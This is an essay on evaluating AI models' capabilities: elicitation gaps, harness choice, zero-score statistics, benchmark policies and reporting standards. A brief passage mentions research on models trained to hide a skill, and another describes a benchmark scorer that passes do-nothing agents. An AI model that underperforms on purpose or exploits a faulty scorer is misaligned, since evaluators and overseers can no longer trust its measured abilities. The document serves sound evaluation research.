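### What it means to be able to do something

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" but still know the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who study machine failures should make the same distinction.

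Firestone's examples from psychology show that the distinction can reveal a hidden ability or point to a missing one. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air. They have the knowledge, but their poor control of their hands hides it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them sign language instead. He learned some words but never the grammar, even though he no longer had to speak, which made a missing ability much more likely.

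Evaluators can't observe competence directly, so they need a definition they can test. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, how the software picks each token, and the rest of the harness.

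Here, an output counts as "trying" to do a task if the task is the best explanation for the output, which implies nothing about intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for this. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets the sum right but fails this test.

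Under this definition, a refusal or an error message does not count as a failed attempt, so the evaluator sets it aside. That would favor Gemma, which declined most of the X-ray questions in one test but got nearly all the others right. Harding and Sharadin add that the evidence becomes less reliable as evaluators discard a larger share of outputs, and in that test only 16 of 100 answers would remain.

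Under this definition, reliable success in one set of conditions establishes an ability, but no number of failures can rule one out, just as no number of failures can rule out an elicitation gap.

### Does a harness reveal an ability or supply one?

Harding and Sharadin define a model by its parameters and architecture. A better prompt leaves both unchanged, so it can reveal what the model could already do. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and so makes a new model, whose successes are only indirect evidence about the old one. That evidence is stronger when very little training is needed, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of training it takes. They would also treat a harness that chains many model calls in complex ways as a change to the architecture.

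Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, are more willing to treat success after training as a sign of existing ability. They gave VLMs puzzles with six pictures that follow a rule, six that don't, and one more to classify. For some puzzles, training a few extra input vectors was enough, with the model's own parameters frozen. They take this as strong evidence that the model already had "dormant" reasoning. Puzzles about more complex relations required changing the model's parameters.

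Frozen parameters don't settle the matter, because trained vectors can carry information about the task, much as a solved example in a prompt can. It seems more useful to ask what a change adds:

| What the change adds | Example | Elicitation or help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | A repaired parser or a higher token limit | Elicitation |
| General facts about the task | An explanation of how a switch opens a gate | Elicitation, unless the test is meant to measure discovering those facts |
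| Facts about the item being tested | A text description of the maze or a menu of walkable places | Help with part of the task |
| Practice on similar items | Fine-tuning | Elicitation only if the rules permit training, and weaker evidence about the original model as the training grows |

Harding and Sharadin worry about "gerrymandered" conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. Their test for trying excludes this case, since the model would keep repeating the supplied answer even if the evaluator changed the question. The test works less well for a waypoint menu, because a model that picks sensibly from the menu is trying to navigate. A better control there is to run a random chooser or a much weaker model in the same harness. If either scores nearly as well as the original model, most of the original score comes from the harness.

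### Seven checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An evaluator can stop if one of them fully explains the zero score, but often several causes overlap.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs for invalid and truncated outputs | That the parser or a limit produced some of the zeros | Whether those answers would have been right, until someone rescores or reruns them |
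| Have a person use the same interface | That the observations and controls are sufficient for the task | That the information reaches the model in a form it can use |
| Replace one stage with correct information | That this stage was holding the score down, if the score rises | Whether the model lacks that skill or the interface hides it |
| Test subtasks separately | Which of the necessary skills the model has | That it can combine them |
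| Read the answer probabilities | A preference for the right answer that the model's text didn't express | That the ability is absent, if the result is at chance |
| Vary the interface, then score the best version on held-out tasks | That an elicitation gap exists, if the score rises | That there is no gap, if it doesn't |
| Fine-tune on a little data | That the input contains enough information and the model can learn the task cheaply | That the original model could already do it |

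No check is conclusive, and an evaluator who stops after the first may draw the wrong conclusion. In the particle-jet study, a clearer prompt removed nearly all the invalid outputs from three models, but the models were then only guessing.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that careful comparisons of people and algorithms on the same task support accurate claims about how well the algorithms perform. When the comparison is meant to explain a model's zero score, the person should work under the model's restrictions as far as possible. Firestone describes an experiment with patterns that look like noise to people but that an image-recognition network confidently labels "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who also had to choose from such labels agreed with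 it more often than chance. The network's answers looked bizarre partly because "none of these" was not an option.

Replacing a stage and testing subtasks work best together. In the Sokoban tests, the two checks showed that three models could recall the rules but couldn't apply them to a board, while either check alone would have left more explanations possible.

Fine-tuning needs its own held-out tests. Vompa and colleagues tested their tuned models on concepts absent from the training data and on a new prompt layout. When they had trained only the layer that connects vision to language, the gains did not carry over to the new layout, apparently because the model had learned to handle only one form of the question. Researchers who have trained models to hide a skill have generally found that fine-tuning brings it back more reliably than prompting does, though not every time.

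### Two navigation models that scored zero

In *ZeroVLN*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used answer probabilities to investigate a set of zero scores. They compared their navigation system, also called ZeroVLN, with two existing designs, NaVILA and DualVLN. All three started from the same VLM, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used the same 34,445 training episodes. NaVILA learned to write movement commands as numbers, and DualVLN learned to mark a point in the image to walk towards. In ZeroVLN, the VLM describes each movement in words and a separate controller carries it out, so the VLM changed very little.

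The researchers then gave the models twelve tests of general vision. NaVILA and DualVLN scored zero on all of them. When asked which object was nearest, for example, they replied with navigation commands.

To test whether this was only a failure to follow instructions, Huang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of seven of the tests. They put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply and read the probability of each option letter as the next token. They counted the most probable letter as the answer, even if a token other than the option letters was more probable.

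| Model | Average score from written answers, twelve tests | Correct from probabilities, 700 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | 59.5% | 440 (62.9%) |
| ZeroVLN | 59.2% | 434 (62.0%) |
| NaVILA | 0% | 280 (40.0%) |
| DualVLN | 0% | 255 (36.4%) |
| Random guessing | | About 227 (32.5%) |

Bypassing the format removed the zeros but restored only a small part of the original ability. Huang and colleagues describe both models as close to chance. That description fits DualVLN, but NaVILA answered 53 more questions correctly than expected from guessing, and luck would normally account for only about 12. NaVILA kept roughly a quarter of the original model's advantage over guessing, and DualVLN kept about an eighth.

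Huang and colleagues conclude that the visual capabilities in the two models' parameters deteriorated substantially. The readout supports this but doesn't prove it, because reading letters after "Answer:" is also an interface, which training on movement commands may have damaged. NaVILA reached the goal in 46.5% of the R2R-CE navigation episodes, compared with 19.0% for the original VLM with simple movement tools. It could hardly have done that without recognising doors, stairs and furniture, so some of its visual ability may have survived in a form that helps it choose movements but not letters. A good next test would be to retrain NaVILA on a few hundred ordinary questions. If most of the lost accuracy came back, most of the visual ability was probably still there.

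### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), a study of older models, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared whole VLMs with their own vision encoders, the components that turn images into lists of numbers for the language model.

Most of the tasks needed no training to read the encoder. In one, the first picture has a marked point and the second has four, labelled A to D, and the question is which of the four corresponds to it. A short program compares the encoder's numbers for the reference point with those for each option and picks the most similar. For judging depth, the researchers trained a small extra network on other photographs. The full VLM received the same pictures with a written question. These are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

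| Task | Encoder alone | Full VLM | Full VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

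Guessing would score 25% on the first three tasks and 50% on the next two. On several tasks, the VLM did no better with the picture than with a blank image, and the answer letters it chose most often were much the same in both cases.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They applied the same kind of readout to the later layers of the VLM and found that most of the information remained, though some faded in the last layer. They tuned the prompt by training up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples, changing the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task. They conclude that the language model failed to use visual information it had received.

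Whether unused information counts as a capability is debatable. A photograph of an eye chart contains all the letters, and a simple program could extract them, but the photograph can't read. The researchers also designed the readout to treat the most similar point as the answer. The full VLM failed to make that comparison under every prompt they tried, so by Harding and Sharadin's definition there is no sign that it could do the task.

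However, comparing similarity was enough to extract the information, and moderate training of the language model recovered much of it. For practical purposes, a company that wants to use the VLM as released should conclude that the model can't match points between pictures. Someone assessing what others could do with the downloaded parameters should treat the ability as readily recoverable. An evaluator can report both answers as long as they specify which system each describes.

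The main VLMs in the study used a language model from 2023, although three more widely used VLMs of the time showed the same pattern. In the puzzle experiments by Vompa and colleagues, most VLMs still did no better than a simple readout of their visual data. But Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 93.6% of one set correctly, compared with 86.8% for the readout, so a readout's accuracy is not an upper limit on the model's.

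### ActiveVision and the effect of tools

ActiveVision has the largest gap between people and models of the tests discussed here. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents its 17 tasks, which require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting closed loops. A program draws each puzzle with a known answer, and an image generator turns the drawing into a realistic picture. Each task has five pictures, for a total of 85.

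GPT-5.5 did best of six frontier models, with 9 correct answers (10.6%). Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. Their success shows that the pictures contain the answers and that the image generator hadn't spoiled many of them. The models still may not have received every detail, because the people worked at their own pace on a web page while each model got the picture once, in a single message.

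Other checks make a simple interface failure less likely. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per picture. It also scored 2.4% without the picture, so having the picture didn't improve its score when it used no reasoning. Partial credit wouldn't have raised the path-following scores much either, since the models usually lost the path within the first two steps.

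Tools made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues put three of the models into coding agents that could write programs and inspect the image:

| Model | Picture only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |

The tools contained no information about the particular pictures, and the models wrote the code themselves. The 50.6% is therefore a fair measure of how well Fable 5 solves visual problems with a computer, and its 3.5% would badly understate that ability. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure visual perception, and an agent that counts regions by thresholding pixels avoids much of the need for it. About half the tool calls handled images instead of code, so some of the gain may come from enlarging parts of the picture. A run with a zoom tool and no code would separate the effect of zooming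 from that of writing code.

Some failures remained even when the models had tools. GPT-5.5 solved 1 of the 25 path-following puzzles, Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Fable 5 solved 10. None of the three counted the tangled loops correctly in any picture. The agents also accepted faulty results when the errors were plainly visible in their own marked-up images. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the agent submitted the route anyway. These failures are good evidence that the models' visual weakness did not come only from the way they received the pictures.

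All six models date from July 2026 or earlier. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all the picture mazes in *Lost in the Grid*, so newer models may well do better on ActiveVision too, but their scores on it are unknown. The programs that draw the puzzles can generate as many training examples as needed, so it would be easy to fine-tune an open-weight model and see how quickly it learns.

### How much does a zero rule out?

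GPT-5.5 scored 0 out of 5 on 11 of the 17 ActiveVision tasks, which sounds like 11 missing abilities. But five trials say very little. If a model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Highest success rate still compatible with it |
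|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 6% |
| 0 of 100 | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1% |

A model that solves four out of ten puzzles of a given kind can still score 0 of 5 on them by chance. If GPT-5.5 had the same 10.6% chance on every ActiveVision picture, we would expect it to score zero on about 10 of the 17 tasks. It scored zero on 11, which is therefore no evidence that those tasks are harder for it than the other six. The overall score is much more informative because it uses all 85 pictures.

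Repeating the same items doesn't solve the problem. Ten attempts at each of five pictures make 50 trials, but if one picture is unusually hard, the model will probably fail all ten attempts at it. The trials are not independent, so the 6% limit would be too low.

The limit also applies only to the interface tested, because more trials reduce the uncertainty from luck but don't fix a broken parser. If NaVILA had failed 1,000 questions in a row with written answers, the formula would have put its success rate below 0.3%, yet it got 40% right when Huang and colleagues read its probabilities instead.

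### The cost of choosing the best harness

An evaluator who responds to a zero by trying many harnesses risks overestimating the model instead. Suppose the model's true success rate is 10% with each of 20 harnesses, and the evaluator runs all of them on the same 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the best harness will score about 19% on average. That is nearly double the true rate, and the evaluator might credit the harness for a lead that is due to chance.

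Trying many harnesses can also produce a nonzero score by chance. If a model's true success rate is 1%, it has a 61% chance of solving none of the 50 tasks with a single harness, but with 20 harnesses it will almost certainly solve at least one task if the results are independent. In practice, the effect is usually smaller because different harnesses tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

AISI's remedy, separate tasks for tuning and testing, removes this bias if the evaluator runs only the harness that scored best in tuning on the test tasks. The test tasks should also differ from the tuning tasks in the ways that matter. If the harness contains advice that suits one maze layout, new mazes with that layout won't expose the problem. Publishing the number of harnesses tried also helps, since a reader would interpret the best of two very differently from the best of 200.

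Held-out tasks guard against a lucky score, but they do not show how much of the score comes from the harness. A harness that supplies half of every answer will do the same on new tasks, so the score will not drop. To detect this, the evaluator still needs to run the random chooser or the weaker model in the same harness.

### Working through one zero

In an invented example, a small open-weight VLM scores 0 of 50 at reading electricity meters. Each time, it receives one photograph of a five-dial meter and has to reply with a five-digit number.

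1. Logs. The parser rejected 34 replies because the model had added "kWh", and 6 more stopped at the token limit. With both problems fixed, the model gets 3 of 50 right. The exact zero was an error of measurement, but most of the answers are still wrong.
2. Person. Somebody reads the photographs at the size the model receives and gets 48 of 50 right, so resizing hasn't destroyed the answers.
3. Correct information. The evaluator describes the pointers in words, for example "dial 1: between 3 and 4", and the model gets 46 of 50. It knows how to turn pointer positions into a reading, so the trouble lies in getting them from the photograph.
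4. Subtask. When it sees one dial at a time, the model names the right digit 62% of the time. Five independent dials at that rate would give a correct reading 9% of the time, which fits 3 of 50 reasonably well.
5. Probabilities. The most probable digit is right 63% of the time. The model's written answers are not hiding a better one.
6. Other interfaces. On 30 other meters, the evaluator tries six set-ups. The best gives the model a zoom tool to operate itself, and it reads 9 of 30. On 100 new meters the same set-up scores 21%, so the first figure was probably a little lucky.
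7. Fine-tuning. After training on 200 photographs, the model reads 78 of 100 meters of a make that was not in the training data.

The original model can read about one meter in five when it can zoom in. The remaining failures seem to come mainly from its weakness at reading dials, although a seventh set-up might still do better. The fine-tuned version scored 78%, and the evaluator should publish that score, labeled as fine-tuned, because anyone who downloads the model could train it the same way.

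## Should models be compared through one interface or each through its best?

The meter-reading model in that example could score 0%, 6%, 21% or 78%, depending on the interface and whether the rules allow training. Anyone comparing it with a second model also has to decide whether to use the same interface for both or the best one for each. Evaluators follow three policies, each suited to a different question.

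| Policy | Who argues for it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal interface for every model | ARC Prize | Which model does better under the same conditions? |
| The developer's own interface for each model | OpenAI | How well will the model work for its customers? |
| The strongest elicitation the evaluator can find | METR and AISI | How much could the model do in capable hands? |

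### The case for a common interface

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that none benefits from extra information, context, strategy or answers. Models can use only the tools listed in the published configuration, and never web search, because it could leak the semi-private games. Companies also publish their own scores, but ARC Prize considers a fair comparison between them impossible because their prompts, choice of tasks and much else differ.

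ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness, so on that view keeping good notes is part of the test.

OpenAI believes a test should resemble ordinary use. It retains its models' private reasoning during training and in its products, so a harness that discards it tests the models under unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI advises people comparing models to rely on tests that use its production settings.

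ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, labelled separately, because they "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard harness compares companies' models on the same terms, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Besides the score, the choice of harness affects token use and speed, which matter to customers. In ARC Prize's comparison of the 167 combinations of game and effort level that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and, according to TNW, were about 3.7 times as fast.

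### The same interface can suit one model better

Testing every model through the same interface can still put some models at a disadvantage, just as left-handed pupils cut badly when a teacher gives everyone right-handed scissors.

Astra's results in the Standard harness are a likely example. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none but only 17.5% with low effort, although more reasoning normally helps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop, and Astra scored 98.0% at low effort with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness keeps a model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. Astra may have done all its reasoning in its replies when effort was set to none, and lost some of it at low effort because that part was private. If so, the Standard harness favours models that reason in their visible replies, even though every company's models are tested the same way.

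Defenders of a common interface can reply that the alternative is worse, because a custom harness may contain a person's solution to the problem, like the grasping procedure in the Show-Harness prompt. Tools can also make the comparison unequal, even when the model writes them itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run code, and Astra built maze solvers and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

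A score from a custom harness also depends on how much work went into the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% officially. The higher score nearly matches Astra's best, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally good. A different team built each harness, and Strands presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize controls access to the others.

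The developer's own interface isn't always the best. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two coding products with METR's standard harnesses, one of which simply lets the model act, read the result and act again. Claude Code did not outperform the standard harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5. A simple common harness may therefore lower some models' scores very little on some tasks, even though it lowered Astra's score a great deal on ARC-AGI-3.

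For public rankings, ARC Prize's two labelled scores seem a good compromise, provided that the developer's features are general ones that any customer can use. Small open-weight models may still be at a disadvantage, because often no company maintains such features for them. ARC Prize normally tests models on a commercial service only if the service earns over $10 million a month, because it expects large companies to have strong reasons to make models generally useful instead of good at one benchmark. Evaluators of small models could build a generic adapter themselves. Open-weight models usually expose their reasoning as ordinary text, so a harness can retain and compact it.

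### Two models and three comparisons

In this invented example, two models fill in web forms from screenshots. Each score comes from the same 1,000 tasks, and all tuning used other tasks.

| Comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common interface | 38% | 3% |
| Best published interface for each | 52% (5 set-ups tried, $1 per task) | 64% (200 set-ups tried, $6 per task) |
| Equal effort and cost (20 set-ups tried, $1 per task) | 55% | 45% |

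Model A scores higher than Model B through the common interface and when effort and cost are equal, but B scores higher when each model uses its best published interface. B's 3% through the common interface is mostly an elicitation failure, because B reaches 45% for $1 per task. A's published 52% wasn't its best either, since trying 15 more set-ups raised it to 55%.

A company should choose A if its software is fixed and works like the common interface, or if it can adapt its software but can spend only $1 per task. A company willing to spend $6 might prefer B, but the table doesn't show what A could do for $6. A safety evaluator would ignore the ranking and conclude that A can complete at least 55% of such tasks and B at least 64%.

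Equal effort is hard to arrange. Engineers who have used a model for a year will get more out of twenty set-ups than people who are new to it. Equal spending isn't neutral, because prices change and a dollar buys far more tokens from some models than from others. Evaluators can at least record the hours, money and number of set-ups used for each model.

### Why safety evaluators worry most about low scores

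A safety test that overestimates a model's capabilities may lead the developer to delay a harmless product or add unnecessary safeguards. If the test underestimates them, the developer may release a model that helps people cause serious harm, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Evaluators also have less time, perhaps a few weeks, while users can keep trying new methods for years. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited hidden capabilities from models long after release. According to AISI, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

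METR's 2024 guidelines therefore try to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. The evaluator improves the harness on development tasks, runs the final test, and treats the remaining failures in one of three ways:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The evaluator repairs them even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success.
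- Real failures have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development tasks but leaves them alone in the final test.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix that helps with some tasks and might hurt on others. The evaluator may treat them as spurious, or fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever remains.

Several of the earlier cases fit these categories fairly clearly. Robot commands with meaningless names would cause spurious failures, because every prompt could include an explanation of the controls. Failures caused by the unexplained maze switches would probably count as real, since METR puts missing facts about particular tasks in that category. Failures are spurious when a token limit is set too low by mistake, but METR calls it a trade-off when an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully.

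Misclassified failures can bias the result in either direction. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they fix real failures, and may underestimate it if they overlook failures that were easy to fix. A low success rate even on easy tasks is one warning sign of poor elicitation. METR also wants evaluators to read every final run that fell short of the best result and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, a claim that a second team would ideally try to disprove.

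Outside evaluators can't always judge this alone. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation.

AISI also considers who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so AISI uses different kinds of elicitation to represent them. Its researchers begin with a baseline and a pilot study, and they record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

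### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns similar ideas into commitments. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, and companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The Commission can enforce that law from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

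The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" in order to measure their full range. The main requirements are in Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

- Evaluations must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation".
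- The techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation".
- Evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk.
- They must also "match the expected use context", for example by providing the same tools.

The Code therefore combines two of the three policies. Matching misuse actors calls for strong elicitation, and matching expected use calls for a setup close to the developer's product. The Code doesn't require all companies to use the same interface.

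Another appendix, on resources, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and asks for enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". It also says evaluators should, where appropriate, get access to the model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The glossary's examples of good practice include rerunning a test while varying individual parts of it, which is a protocol sweep.

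Underestimating a model could be especially harmful where the Code lets a company skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks. An interface that suits the earlier model better could lower the new model's relative score and help it qualify wrongly. The Code's evaluation rules, including "state-of-the-art" elicitation, also apply to these benchmarks. This should reduce the danger, but the elicitation standard is vague and outsiders will find it hard to check.

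### How much do published studies disclose?

In *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often research papers describe the models and settings they tested. They searched a scholarly database and found 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 that mentioned language models. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The researchers checked its work against a sample they had labelled by hand.

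They could obtain the full text of 4,766 papers, with these results:

| Information | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Abstracts disclose much less than full texts, and only 2.2% of those on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on.

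Many papers also tested old or weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because most papers didn't give a test date, so the researchers assumed testing took place about 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

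About half of the abstracts (52.5%) nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general. A zero from one old model without tools can easily become a claim that "AI can't do this". Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far their models were behind the frontier.

The audit doesn't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because nobody reran the experiments with better models or settings. It also measures whether a paper described its prompting, not whether the prompts were good. The papers with available full texts aren't a random sample, and few of the disclosure questions are specific to images.

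The researchers propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI. They would have journals reject a paper that omits the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Reporting these details takes about two sentences and would prevent much confusion about which model a paper tested. The checklist isn't enough to explain a near-zero score, though, because none of its items specifically covers image resolution, invalid outputs or truncated responses.

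### Flaws that no harness can fix

If a benchmark's tasks or scorer are broken, neither a common interface nor each model's best one will give a sound comparison. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such flaws. It separates task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested) from outcome validity (the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded).

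τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, failed the outcome check. Some of its requests are impossible to fulfil, so the correct result is an unchanged database, and the scorer accepted an agent that did nothing at all. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. On a benchmark like this, an agent that can't do anything useful scores well above zero, and one that tries and makes mistakes may score lower. Zhu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, had too few checks to catch some wrong solutions. They estimate that flaws of these kinds can change an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

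Stronger elicitation can make a faulty scorer more misleading, because an agent with more attempts has more chances to find an answer that the scorer wrongly accepts. Evaluators should therefore run a do-nothing agent and a random one before tuning.

### What a report should disclose

A reader who wants to interpret a near-zero score needs the following information:

- The exact model version, the service or hardware that ran it, the number format and the dates of the test.
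- The full prompt, the allowed actions with any explanation of them, and a sample picture at the size the model received.
- The harness version, the tools it offered, and whether it kept earlier reasoning and history.
- The reasoning effort and every limit, with the share of attempts that reached each limit.
- The numbers of invalid outputs, refusals, service errors and readable wrong answers, and how the scorer counted each.
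- The number of separate tasks and the number of runs per task.
- Scores for a random agent, a do-nothing agent and, if possible, a person using the same interface.
- The number of interfaces tried for each model, the tasks used for tuning, and the time and money spent, including on attempts that failed.

Evaluators should also publish the raw outputs unless they are dangerous or would reveal a private test. ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs on each ARC-AGI-3 game, and its policy is to explain why when it omits a reasoning level. Writing down the plan before testing makes it harder to report only the most convenient interface. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for writing such a plan.

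If a report has room for only one of these items, the breakdown of failures is probably the most useful, since it takes little more than counting. For Model B in the invented example, the report might read: "B completed 30 of 1,000 tasks. In 790 of its 970 failures, it clicked just beside the correct button. On 100 other tasks, larger screenshots raised its score from 4% to 41%." These details would help keep readers from concluding that B can't fill in a form.
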